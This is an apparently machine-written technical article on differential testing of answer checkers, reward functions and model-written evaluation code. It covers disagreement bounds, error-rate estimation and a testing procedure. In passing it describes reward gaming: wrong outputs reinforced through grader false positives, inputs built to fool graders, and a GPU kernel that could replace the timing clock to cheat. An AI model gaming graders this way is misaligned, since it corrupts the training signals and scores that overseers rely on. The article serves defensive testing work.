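# Differential testing for reward functions and machine-generated evaluation code

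## What differential testing is and why scoring code needs it

Differential testing finds errors in software by running two or more implementations of the same task on the same inputs and investigating every difference in their outputs. The method developed in compiler testing, but it suits any task that more than one program can perform, including scoring an AI system's answers.

Suppose two programs mark answers to mathematics problems, and a language model answers 0.5 where the reference answer is 1/2. One program compares the two strings and rejects the answer, while the other converts both to numbers and accepts it. If the problem asked for a value, the string comparison has rejected a correct answer, but if it asked for a fraction in lowest terms, the numeric comparison has accepted an answer in the wrong form. In either case, a tester who knows nothing else about the programs now knows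 that one of them marks this answer incorrectly, and has an input that shows it.

Both behaviours are plausible. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that marks answers, which list 1/2 = 0.5 among the equivalences it should accept. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used answer-checking programs on thousands of reference answers, each rewritten by a method that kept it equal to the original. Two of the programs rejected 25.4% and 19.1% of the rewrites in the fractions and decimals group.

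### Graders in training and in evaluation

A grader, which many papers call a verifier, is a program or model that turns an AI system's output into a verdict or score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, sorts graders by what they do with a response. Answer checkers extract the final answer, standardize its notation and test whether it equals a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance by running unit tests on a generated program, which call the code on chosen inputs and check the results. Model-based graders are language models that read the response and judge it.

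Graders have two uses. In training, a grader can serve as the reward function, whose output reinforcement learning maximises. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training a language model this way. RLVR uses a grader in place of the reward model used in earlier practice, a network trained to imitate human preferences. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. The grader gives a fixed reward to each response that it verifies as correct and zero to the rest, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded responses more probable.

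A single wrong verdict can push the policy away from a correct response. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common RLVR algorithm, weights each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem, four of them correct, and one of the correct ones is written as 0.5. With a faultless grader, each correct answer gets a weight of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The string comparison rejects 0.5, so only three answers earn a reward. Those three get about +1.29, while 0.5 gets about −0.77, the same weight as the wrong answers.

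That error, in which the grader rejects a correct output, is a false negative. A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each error its own rate, since a grader can make one error much more often than the other. One of the paper's two corrections to the training update needs only the false-negative rate. False positives pose a separate danger in training because the algorithm reinforces whatever the grader accepts. If a policy happens to produce a wrong output that gets a high reward, it will produce more of it.

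Researchers also use these programs for evaluation, to turn free-text responses into accuracy figures on mathematics benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH. A wrong verdict there distorts the figure people use to compare the model with others, but does not change the model itself. Xin adds that papers almost never state which grader and configuration produced their figures, so readers usually cannot correct for the distortion.

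### The oracle problem

Testers usually run a program on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. The source of those correct outputs is called a test oracle, and many programs don't have one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each result, so only a small number of tests is practical.

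A grader's answer key is an oracle for the model's answer, but not for the grader's own output. The grader judges a pair, the reference and the response, and no key lists the right verdict for every pair. Knowing that the reference is 1/2 does not determine whether the grader should accept 0.5, 2/4, "one half", or 1/2 followed by a full stop. Somebody would have to mark these strings by hand, and a training run produces far more strings than anyone is going to mark.

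A second implementation can stand in for the missing list. The tester writes or finds another grader for the same task, runs both on many responses, and reads only the cases where the verdicts differ. If the two disagree on 2% of 100,000 responses, a person has 2,000 cases to read instead of 100,000. This is weaker than a real oracle because a difference does not show which grader is wrong, and the comparison misses mistakes that both graders share. Another substitute is a metamorphic test, which changes an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output and needs no second program.

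The second implementation can come from the same team. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes a practice at Google in which engineers run two versions of the software on the same input. Someone who upgrades a grader can do the same with the old and new releases. This is a good way to catch verdicts that changed by accident, but it is likely to miss errors already in the old release.

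### From C compilers to Csmith

The standard account of the method is McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), which draws on several years of compiler testing at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. McKeeman started from the oracle problem: "The ugliest problem in testing is evaluating the result of a test." He addressed this by generating C programs at random, giving each one to several compilers and comparing the results. If the results differed, or if one compiler crashed or looped forever, the tester had found a possible bug. Nearly all the tests would reveal nothing, which was acceptable because the method uses computer time to save human effort.

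Some of the bugs were simple. One compiler rejected the legal expression 1==1==1, and another could not handle a number like 0x000001 if it had too many leading zeros. McKeeman reports that the method exposed new bugs every day, and that most of them were in the compilers Digital used for comparison, not in its own. So a second grading program can be worse than the one under test and still expose its bugs, provided it gets some inputs right that the other gets wrong. Somebody first has to sift out the disagreements caused by the second program's own faults.

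He also ran into differences that were nobody's fault. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can produce different results and both be correct. (He calls these cases false positives, which is a different sense of the term from the one that applies to graders.)

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the success that people usually cite for differential testing, dealt with most of that ambiguity before comparing compilers. Its tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have a single meaning. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as following a null pointer, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated. If a test program depends on any of these, it has no single correct output, so a difference between compilers isn't evidence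 of a bug. Csmith avoids them by analysing each program as it writes it and inserting runtime checks. The tool is about 40,000 lines of C++, and most of its complexity comes from this requirement.

Each generated program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. A harness compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If two checksums differ, at least one compiler has a bug. The test doesn't require anyone to work out the correct checksum beforehand.

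Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two big open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on valid input and also silently produced wrong code. One version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out as larger.

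It is less clear how far this record carries over to graders. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, even though the Knight–Leveson experiment had found many shared errors among separately written programs. They suspect that compilers differ enough in their internal representations of a program to fail in different places, and they concede that they would have missed a bug common to all the compilers. Compilers are an especially favourable case because rival teams have built them over many years against a long and precise standard, whereas a grader may be based on only a paragraph of instructions. Anyone comparing two graders therefore has to work out by hand which inputs have a single correct verdict, a task that Csmith handled automatically for compilers.

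### Testing and voting

People easily confuse differential testing with N-version programming, an older idea that also runs several implementations of one task. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed it in 1978, and it has separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. All the versions run in the finished system, which acts on the majority output without anyone first investigating the differences.

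The two methods depend on independence in different ways. Suppose three graders each give the wrong verdict on 1% of inputs. Voting is attractive because, if their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is 0.01, or about 0.03% of the time. If instead half of each grader's errors fall on inputs that the other two also get wrong, the majority is wrong on at least 0.5% of inputs, roughly seventeen times as often, and those wrong verdicts go into the reward or the benchmark score.

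Differential testing suffers much less than voting from the same overlap. If two of these graders made independent errors, comparing them would expose 99% of the inputs on which a given grader is wrong. If they share half of their errors, the comparison exposes 50%, which still gives the tester many errors to repair. Voting is meant to achieve a low error rate in use, so it needs shared errors to be rare, while testing only needs some errors that are not shared. With this much overlap, however, testing cannot show that few errors remain.

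This matters for scoring code because people often propose panels of model-based graders to fix the faults of a single grader. Taking a panel's majority verdict is a form of N-version programming, so it relies on the stronger form of the independence assumption. One study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading judge models together were worth about two independent votes.

In differential testing, a majority vote can hint at which program is wrong. With three or more compilers, Yang and colleagues used the majority to guess which one was at fault, then checked the failing program by hand. Muehlboeck and Henzinger propose differential monitoring, in which a second program runs alongside the first in actual use and serves as its implicit specification. For scoring code, that could mean running two graders during training and setting aside the responses on which they differ,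 although someone would still have to review those responses.

### Evaluation code written by language models

All of this applies to scoring code no matter who writes it, but the quantities change when a language model does. Machine-generated evaluation code includes unit tests that determine whether a program passes, answer checkers that determine whether 0.5 matches 1/2, reward code that turns a response or the final state of a simulated environment into a number, and whole evaluation scripts that load a benchmark, query a model, extract its answers and compute the score.

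*AutoVerifier* (2026) uses an optimisation procedure to build answer-checking rules. In one of its examples, a question asks for a torque in newton metres, the reference answer is 6.79Nm, and the response is 6.79 with no unit. The rule accepts the response only if the question supplies the missing unit, and it abstains if it finds several final numbers or an expression it cannot parse. A plain string comparison would reject the same response, so the two graders would give different verdicts, as they did over 0.5. Even a rule this short depends on several judgements about the task, and any of them could be wrong.

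There is little evidence on how often machine-written graders are wrong. Gupta and Joshi give only one figure, which comes from an audit of coding environments. In that audit, 61.9% of the tests that language models had written to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. The repairs had replaced false positives with false negatives. The audit covered only one kind of code, so the percentage may not hold for answer checkers or reward functions. Errors are a concern whatever the exact rate, because when a grader takes little effort to produce, people produce more of them and read each one less carefully. The total number of errors then rises even if the error rate per grader stays the same.

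By making code easier to write, language models also remove the oldest obstacle to differential testing, the difficulty of getting a second implementation. McKeeman could test C compilers this way because competing C compilers already existed. Several checkers for mathematical answers also exist already. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an analysis of five of them, done before the main training experiments, that included human judgements alongside the checkers' verdicts. Two of the five had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives, and another occasionally stalled. A reward function for a newly built training environment has no existing alternative to compare it with. Until recently, someone would have had to write one from scratch, with about as much work as the original took. Now a language model can write a second version, and a third, from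 the same task description.

McKeeman thought differential testing was easiest to apply to software already in decent shape, because more bug reports don't help a team that already has a long backlog of known bugs. Two carelessly generated graders may differ so often, and over such trivial matters, that nobody reads the whole list of differences. Generating the graders separately also doesn't make them independent. The easiest way to get a second grader is to use the same model and prompt as for the first, and if the first grader leaves out the prompt's "in lowest terms" requirement, the second may well leave it out too.

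## What disagreement proves and what agreement does not

When every response has only one correct verdict, two graders that disagree can't both be right, so their disagreement rate is a lower bound on how often at least one of them is wrong. It doesn't give an upper bound, because it leaves out cases where both make the same mistake.

### Two graders with yes-or-no verdicts

Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two graders, meaning the share of inputs on which each gives the wrong verdict. Let c be the common failure rate, the share on which both are wrong. If the only verdicts are yes and no, two wrong verdicts on the same input must be the same verdict, so the graders disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. The first grader is wrong alone on e₁ − c of the inputs, and the second on e₂ − c. The disagreement rate d is the sum:

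d = (e₁ − c) + (e₂ − c) = e₁ + e₂ − 2c

Since c can't be negative, e₁ + e₂ is at least d, and the worse grader errs on at least d/2 of the inputs. The two graders in the earlier example disagree on 2% of 100,000 responses, so together they gave at least 2,000 wrong verdicts, and at least one of them gave 1,000 or more. If one grader made no errors, the other gave all 2,000. The bound is most useful to a team that has set a standard in advance. If each grader may err on at most 5% of inputs, a disagreement rate above 10% proves, without anyone reading the responses, that at least one grader fails the standard.

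A low disagreement rate proves much less. Two graders with error rates of 1% and no common failures disagree on 2% of inputs. Two graders with error rates of 11% also disagree on 2% if they fail together on 10%. A grader never disagrees with an exact copy of itself, however bad it is. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) computes every combination of error rates consistent with the judges' votes, allowing for correlated errors, and doesn't pick one. For two graders that disagree on 2% of inputs, the possibilities range from nearly perfect graders to a pair that is wrong together on the other 98%.

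A tester who reads the disagreements can learn which of the two graders is better, and by how much, but not whether either is good. Suppose the tester reads all 2,000 and finds the first grader wrong in 1,500 of them and the second in 500. Then e₁ − c is 1.5% and e₂ − c is 0.5%. The common failures cancel when we subtract one from the other, so the first grader's error rate is exactly one percentage point higher on this set of responses.

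To estimate c, someone has to read a random sample of the responses on which the graders agree. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the accuracy of judge models in a panel and find the mistakes they share.

### Outputs with more than two values

Some scoring code returns a number or a string instead of a yes or no. Two implementations can then both be wrong and still differ. Let s be the share of inputs on which both are wrong and give the same output. They agree when both are right, which happens on 1 − e₁ − e₂ + c of the inputs, or when they share a wrong output, so

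d = e₁ + e₂ − c − s

With yes-or-no verdicts, s equals c, which gives the earlier formula. With more possible outputs, s can be smaller, and the comparison exposes some of the inputs on which both implementations fail. If two implementations each err on 11% of inputs, fail together on 10%, and give the same wrong output on only 4%, they disagree on 8% of inputs, compared with 2% for yes-or-no verdicts. The sum e₁ + e₂ is still at least d. But finding one output wrong no longer shows that the other is right, so anyone reviewing a disagreement has to check both.

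Agreement is better evidence of correctness when graders return numeric scores instead of accept or reject. Two faulty graders will often both return "accept" by chance, but two reward functions that both return 0.7312 are unlikely to have reached it through unrelated mistakes. They could still share a mistake, for example if both divide by the number of test cases that ran when the task description calls for the total number.

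Programs with numerical outputs can disagree even when none of them is faulty. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that when separately written programs compare numbers of finite precision, there is no way to guarantee consistent results. For example, if a grader passes any response that scores at least 0.5, one version may compute 0.5000001 and another 0.4999999. Both are acceptable roundings of the same quantity, but one version passes the response and the other fails it. Even if a tolerance treated the two scores as equal, the verdicts would still differ. This disagreement proves nothing about either version, because the assumption of one correct output doesn't hold here, just as it doesn't for a C program whose meaning the standard leaves open.

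### Estimating error rates from three graders

Two graders never determine their own error rates, but three can if their errors are independent. Independence means that the first two graders fail together on e₁e₂ of the inputs, so their disagreement rate is d₁₂ = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂. This rearranges into a product:

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

The quantity 1 − 2e is 1 for a faultless grader and 0 for a coin flip. Three graders form three pairs, which gives three such equations for three unknown error rates. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include the first grader, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, cancels the other two graders and leaves the square of 1 − 2e₁. Hence

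1 − 2e₁ = √[(1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)]

Suppose the true error rates are 5%, 10% and 20%. The disagreement rates are then d₁₂ = 14%, d₁₃ = 23% and d₂₃ = 26%. The formula gives 1 − 2e₁ = √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = √0.81 = 0.9, so e₁ is 5%, which is correct. Swapping the graders' places in the formula gives the other two rates, 10% and 20%. The only other assumption is that each grader is right more than half the time. It is needed because graders that are wrong 95%, 90% and 80% of the time would disagree at the same rates.

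This result requires no correct answers, but it depends completely on the graders' errors being independent. Suppose the same three graders all get a tenth of the inputs wrong, for example by accepting a decimal where the problem asked for a fraction. On the other nine tenths, they err independently at the old rates. The first grader's true error rate is then 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%. Disagreements occur only in the nine tenths, so the three disagreement rates fall to 12.6%, 20.7% and 23.4%. The formula now gives about 0.908 for 1 − 2e₁, which puts the first grader's error rate at about 4.6%.

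| Grader | True rate, independent errors | Estimate | True rate, with shared failures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 14.5% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 19% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 28% | 17.7% |

The first grader's error rate has almost tripled, but the estimate of it has gone down. The formula counts shared failures as agreements, so they make every grader look more accurate. A large block of shared failures is plausible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judge models were all wrong on 5.1% of items, when less than one item in the whole set would be expected if their errors were independent.

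The pairwise disagreement rates don't reveal the problem, because graders with independent errors at rates of 4.6%, 8.8% and 17.7% would produce the same disagreement rates. Counting how often all three agree doesn't help either. With yes-or-no verdicts, any split is two against one, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The share of unanimous verdicts can therefore be calculated from the three disagreement rates.

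Sometimes the formula does fail visibly, giving a negative error rate or the square root of a negative number. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out a subtler sign of failure. A grader's error rate on a finite set of inputs is a ratio of whole numbers, so if the formula leaves a square root that doesn't simplify to a fraction, the errors on that set were not independent. This check is probably too sensitive to be much use, because even graders with unrelated faults will rarely produce counts that fit independence exactly. The leftover root also doesn't show how far off the estimate is.

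### The statistical background

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate the error rates of people who record facts about patients when the true facts are unavailable. Their method starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority answer for each patient. It estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to revise the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. It handles questions with more than two possible answers. For graders, it can also estimate false positive and false negative rates separately, which the formula above combines. In its usual form, the model assumes that observers err independently given the true answer.

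Medical researchers use related models to evaluate diagnostic tests when no fully reliable test exists to check them against, and they have met the same problem. Two tests that measure the same substance in the blood tend to fail on the same patients, much as two graders that use the same parsing library may fail on the same expressions. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring this dependence can bias the accuracy estimates. But adding the dependence to the model requires extra parameters. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that this left more parameters than the data could determine, so the model no longer had a unique solution.

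*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) brought the three-way calculation to machine learning and counted the equations for the general case. With N classifiers there are 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for each group that might fail together, but only 2^N − N − 1 equations, one for each agreement rate. Three classifiers give seven unknowns and four equations. Infinitely many solutions fit, and the paper's preferred method chooses the one whose errors are closest to independent.

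One test of the method used NELL, a system that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as city or river. The test data had about 20,000 labelled examples in each of 15 categories. NELL's developers had tried to make its classifiers err independently by giving them different evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase or the verbs that occur with it. The classifiers still erred together roughly nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The formula that assumes independence was off from the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates fell outside the possible range. The method that relaxes this assumption was off by 0.5 points. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a story, the relaxed method was off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and by 11 with four.

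So the method can work well on classifiers whose errors are far from independent. But preferring the least dependent solution is a guess about the classifiers that unlabelled data cannot test. In the example with the shared tenth, a fully independent solution fits the disagreement rates perfectly, so the method would choose it and report a 4.6% error rate for a grader that is wrong 14.5% of the time.

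### What zero disagreements supports

Two graders often agree on every input in a test batch. If their true disagreement rate is d, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent random inputs is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for d gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no disagreements in 1,000 inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that d is at most 0.3%, and with none in 10,000, at most 0.03%.

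Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate it with a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the rate of serious reactions. The old agent's known rate was 0.15%, so the new one could still be twelve times as dangerous. They also warn against treating the bound as an estimate. One author's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the 3/n bound as the test's false-positive rate seems cautious, but it put the chance that she had the disorder at only 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate.

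*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, applies the rule to its own checking. A second model re-judged 40 of the study's scoring decisions and agreed with all of them, which bounds the disagreement rate at about 7%. But the study was concerned with error rates around 0.5%, and a bound that low would have required some 600 decisions without a disagreement. The paper adds that this agreement is not verification, since the two models could share errors. That limit is more serious because a larger sample wouldn't remove it. The 3/n bound applies to d, and c would remain unknown even if d were exactly zero.

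The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. For example, when the reference answer is 1/2, the string comparison rejects 0.500000 and the numeric comparison accepts it. A tester who feeds both graders random six-digit decimals between 0 and 1 has a one-in-a-million chance per input of drawing that value, the only one on which they disagree. After 10,000 inputs, the tester will almost certainly have seen no disagreements and will correctly conclude that d is below 0.03% for random decimals. But a language model that solves the problem will write 0.5, on which the graders also disagree, far more than 0.03% of the time.

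Random testing can miss rare disagreements even when the test inputs come from the right distribution. If two graders disagree on one response in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. A training run with ten million responses would include about a hundred. If one of the graders is the reward function and wrongly accepts those responses, training may also make them more common. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about judge models in evaluation. A judge's error rates can depend on the records of agent behaviour it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another.

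### Incoherence between sampled programs

The same lower bound applies to programs sampled from a language model. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model's programs are wrong without having a correct program. The paper defines a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs, sampled independently from the model, give different outputs on a randomly drawn input. The model's error is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output on such an input. The error is at least half the incoherence, which follows from e₁ + e₂ ≥ d when both programs have the same average error rate.

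Any observed disagreement therefore proves that the model's error on the task is above zero. Valentin and colleagues say that this test never produces false positives, which is true if each input has only one correct output. They list ambiguous task descriptions, which can make two reasonable programs differ, among the threats to their results. They also prove a version of the 3/n rule. If about 3/ε trials produce no disagreement, incoherence is at most ε with 95% confidence, provided each trial draws a fresh pair of programs and a fresh input.

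Sampling that many programs takes a lot of compute, so the researchers drew ten programs per task and reused them across 1,000 inputs, which they made by altering the benchmark's test inputs. They tested 16 language models on two sets of short Python problems, the 164 tasks of HumanEval and 426 hand-checked tasks from MBPP. Both benchmarks include correct solutions, so the researchers could measure the true error and how much of it incoherence had revealed.

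On average, incoherence flagged 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors and 66% of those in HumanEval. When the programs for a task showed no disagreement, the mean share of inputs on which a program was wrong fell from 30% to 19% on MBPP and from 11% to 5% on HumanEval. Almost all of these remaining errors were common failures, in which all ten programs gave the same wrong output.

Adding programs helped more than adding test inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task flagged 40% of the faulty tasks and comparing ten flagged 72%, but using five times as many programs, fifty per task, raised the figure only to 81%. Going from 100 test inputs to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the model's choice of words more random, increased it from 54% to 81%. These results fit the fact that extra inputs can't expose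 an error shared by every program, while extra or more varied programs may include one without the error.

The averages also hide large differences between models. An extended version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives the results for each model. On HumanEval, LLaMA 3 8B, a small model, had an error of 21.4% and an incoherence of 19.5%, which guarantees an error of at least 9.8%. Disagreement flagged 92% of its faulty tasks, and its error on the tasks without disagreement was only 2.6%. Claude 4 Opus had an error of 6.3% and an incoherence of 0.7%, so the guaranteed minimum was about 0.3%. Disagreement flagged 30% of its faulty tasks, and its error on the tasks without disagreement was 6.0%, almost the same as its overall rate, so agreement among its ten programs was hardly evidence of correctness.

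This depends on how varied the model's mistakes are, not just on how strong the model is. DeepSeek R1 had a comparably low error of 7.2%, yet disagreement flagged 75% of its faulty tasks. A tester can't tell how varied a model's mistakes are from the agreement rate alone.

Valentin and colleagues also argue that incoherence can reliably replace correct solutions when comparing models. When they ranked the 16 models by the number of tasks without disagreement, the order almost matched the ranking by correctness, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. But this worked partly because the most consistent models in the study were also among the most accurate. A model that wrote the same wrong program every time would rank first. Both benchmarks consist of small, well-specified functions, so the result may not hold for graders written from a looser description.

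## Running the comparison step by step

Because a difference between two graders proves an error only when the input has one correct verdict, the procedure starts by settling what the correct verdicts are:

1. Write the contract, which states which responses the graders should handle and which they should accept.
2. Collect inputs: real model outputs, mutations of correct answers, and responses designed to fool a grader.
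3. Run every grader on every input in a separate process with a time limit.
4. Record each result as accept, reject or no verdict.
5. Pick out the inputs on which the results differ.
6. Shrink each of those inputs to a minimal one that still produces the difference.
7. Assign a cause: the first grader is wrong, the second is wrong, or the contract is silent.
8. Fix the faulty grader, or the contract.
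9. Run the comparison again on mutations that played no part in the fixes.

### Writing the contract

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows why the contract has to come first. The paper covers graders for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. One task asks for a custom implementation of addition and forbids handing the work to a library. Another asks for a custom matrix multiplication but permits the library's addition routine to add a constant term at the end. The grader has to apply each task's own rule, because banning the routine everywhere would reject a legitimate solution to the second task, and allowing it everywhere would accept a cheat on the first.

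For mathematical answers, a contract has to specify whether 0.5 is acceptable for 1/2, whether a missing unit matters, and whether the answer must follow a marker such as "Final answer:". Existing graders differ on these points by design, so Xin recorded which groups of rewrites each grader is meant to handle. If a grader wasn't meant to extract boxed answers, for example, Xin didn't count it as a defect when it rejected one. Xin put rewrites whose correct verdict depends on the contract in a separate category and reported them as ambiguous. Xin concedes that these assignments are judgement calls, and published them so that others could contest them.

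Nobody will think of everything at this stage, so half a page is probably enough if the tester expects to amend it at step 7.

### Choosing the inputs

Real model outputs show how the graders behave on the responses they have to score. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. But unusual answer forms are rare in real outputs. Set and interval notation made up only 0.1% of the reference answers that Xin collected, so Xin added 2,000 synthetic answers. Some engineers at Google have the same problem with production data, and Gulzar and colleagues describe sampling tools at Google that pick records to cover all the possible values of each field.

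Mutations fill some of the gaps, and the correct verdict on a mutated answer can be known in advance. Adding a full stop after 1/2 doesn't change its value, so a grader that accepts "1/2" and rejects "1/2." is wrong under any sensible contract. Adding 1 to the answer changes its value, so a grader that still accepts it is also wrong. These are metamorphic tests, and they address the main weakness of differential testing because they expose an error even when every grader makes it.

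The labels on mutations need checking as well. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit in which a frozen grader's verdicts differed from the predefined labels on 9 of 1,200 mutated outputs. That count came before any human review, so some of the nine mutations may not have had the effect given in their labels.

Responses designed to fool a grader have to get past its initial checks. McKeeman sorted test programs into seven levels, from random characters up to complete programs that resemble real ones. Random characters rarely got past the part of a compiler that splits text into words and symbols. A random string is likely to fail just as early in a mathematics grader, while a well-formed solution that states two different final answers tests much more of the grader. However, very crude inputs sometimes fool model-based graders.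 Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

A grader's settings are inputs too. McKeeman generated compiler flags at random along with the programs, and the first test with such flags revealed a compiler that couldn't compile its own header files. Similarly, a reward parser in PyTorch's documentation compares answers differently depending on whether the Math-Verify library is installed, so the same code can give different verdicts on two machines. According to a copy of Math-Verify's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, the order of the reference and the response matters, and the version of the parser it relies on should be kept fixed. A tester who ignores these details may spend a day investigating differences caused by the installation.

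### Running the graders and counting missing verdicts

Running each grader in its own process prevents one crash from ending the whole run and one grader from changing data that another is about to read. Xin ran each check in its own process with a five-second limit. Isolation matters more when the response is itself a program. Li and colleagues started a fresh process for each kernel and protected the shared inputs. They also recorded the identity of the timing functions before loading the kernel, so they could detect a kernel that replaced the clock.

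Some runs will end without a verdict because the grader crashed, ran out of time or couldn't parse the response. If the tester records these as rejections, a broken grader looks excellent. Suppose a grader crashes on all of 100 wrong answers. It has accepted none of them, so its false-positive rate appears to be 0%, though it hasn't judged a single one. Xin's remedy is to report coverage:

coverage = (accepts + rejects) / all inputs

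and to compute error rates over the inputs that received a verdict. With zero coverage the error rate is undefined, and Xin reports it as not available. Li and colleagues apply the same principle to individual verdicts. If their tool fails, the failure alone can't convict a kernel, but the kernel doesn't pass either.

The rate over all inputs is still worth reporting because a training run needs a reward for every response. If the run gives a timeout a reward of zero, the timeout affects the policy the same way a rejection does.

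A grader can also achieve a low error rate by withholding judgement. Li and colleagues used their audit to try to pick one acceptable kernel for each of 232 tasks. It found one for 62 tasks (27%), and at most two of the 62 were unsafe. Six existing graders found a kernel for between 40% and 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of their choices were unsafe. Whether the stricter method is better depends on how serious it is to leave a task without a kernel.

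It also helps to log the method and any extracted answer behind each verdict. Hazy Research's *math500* evaluation first asks a language model whether two answers are equivalent, and falls back on extracting and normalising the answer if that fails. Two runs of this grader on the same response can therefore use different methods, and without a log, a difference between their verdicts is hard to explain.

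Before comparing two graders, the tester should compare each with itself. An engineer in the survey by Gulzar and colleagues ran the same program as both the old and the new version, and the comparison still reported a significant regression. Model-based graders that sample their output are likely to have this problem. If a grader disagrees with itself on 3% of responses, a 4% disagreement rate with another grader is weak evidence that the two graders differ.

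### Shrinking an input

A model's solution may be several pages long, with only a few characters causing the difference. McKeeman's team shrank their test programs automatically. They applied 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept each change that preserved the failure. This typically reduced programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, but it could take more than 10,000 compilations.

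Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, present delta debugging, a general method for reducing an input that causes a failure. It removes large chunks of the input first and smaller ones later, running the test after each removal. It stops at a 1-minimal test case, where removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear. In a case study, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the method reduced them to three. It also cut 896 lines of HTML to the one line responsible. The case study took 139 test runs and about 35 minutes. Zeller and Hildebrandt recommend making this step a standard part of automated testing.

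Shrinking a response can change why two graders disagree without removing the disagreement. Suppose the reference answer is 12, and a long response mentions 12 apples in its first line and ends with "Final answer: 7". A loose grader takes the first number it finds and accepts the response, while a strict grader reads the number after "Final answer:" and rejects it. If the shrinking program deletes the second half of the response, the loose grader still finds 12, but the strict grader now rejects the response because the marker is missing. Further deletions leave only "12". The tester started with a wrong answer that one grader accepted and now has a correct number in a questionable format.

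The fix is to require each deletion to preserve both the difference and the strict grader's extracted answer, 7. The result is then "12 Final answer: 7", which shows the original bug in four words.

### Assigning a cause

Once the input is short, someone checks it against the contract. Any reasonable contract would require rejecting "12 Final answer: 7", so the loose grader is wrong to accept it. But if two graders disagree on whether to accept 0.5 and the contract doesn't specify the answer's form, the disagreement doesn't reveal a bug in either. Someone should then decide whether to accept 0.5, record the decision, and change whichever grader departs from it.

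The person deciding should ideally not know which grader gave which verdict. Li and colleagues had reviewers judge a random sample of 120 kernels blind, and report high agreement between the reviewers and their audit.

Majority vote would take less work, but it can't identify cases the contract doesn't specify. In such a case, if two graders accept 0.5 and one rejects it, the vote marks the third as wrong only because more programmers chose the other convention. The result could be reversed if the tester had picked different graders.

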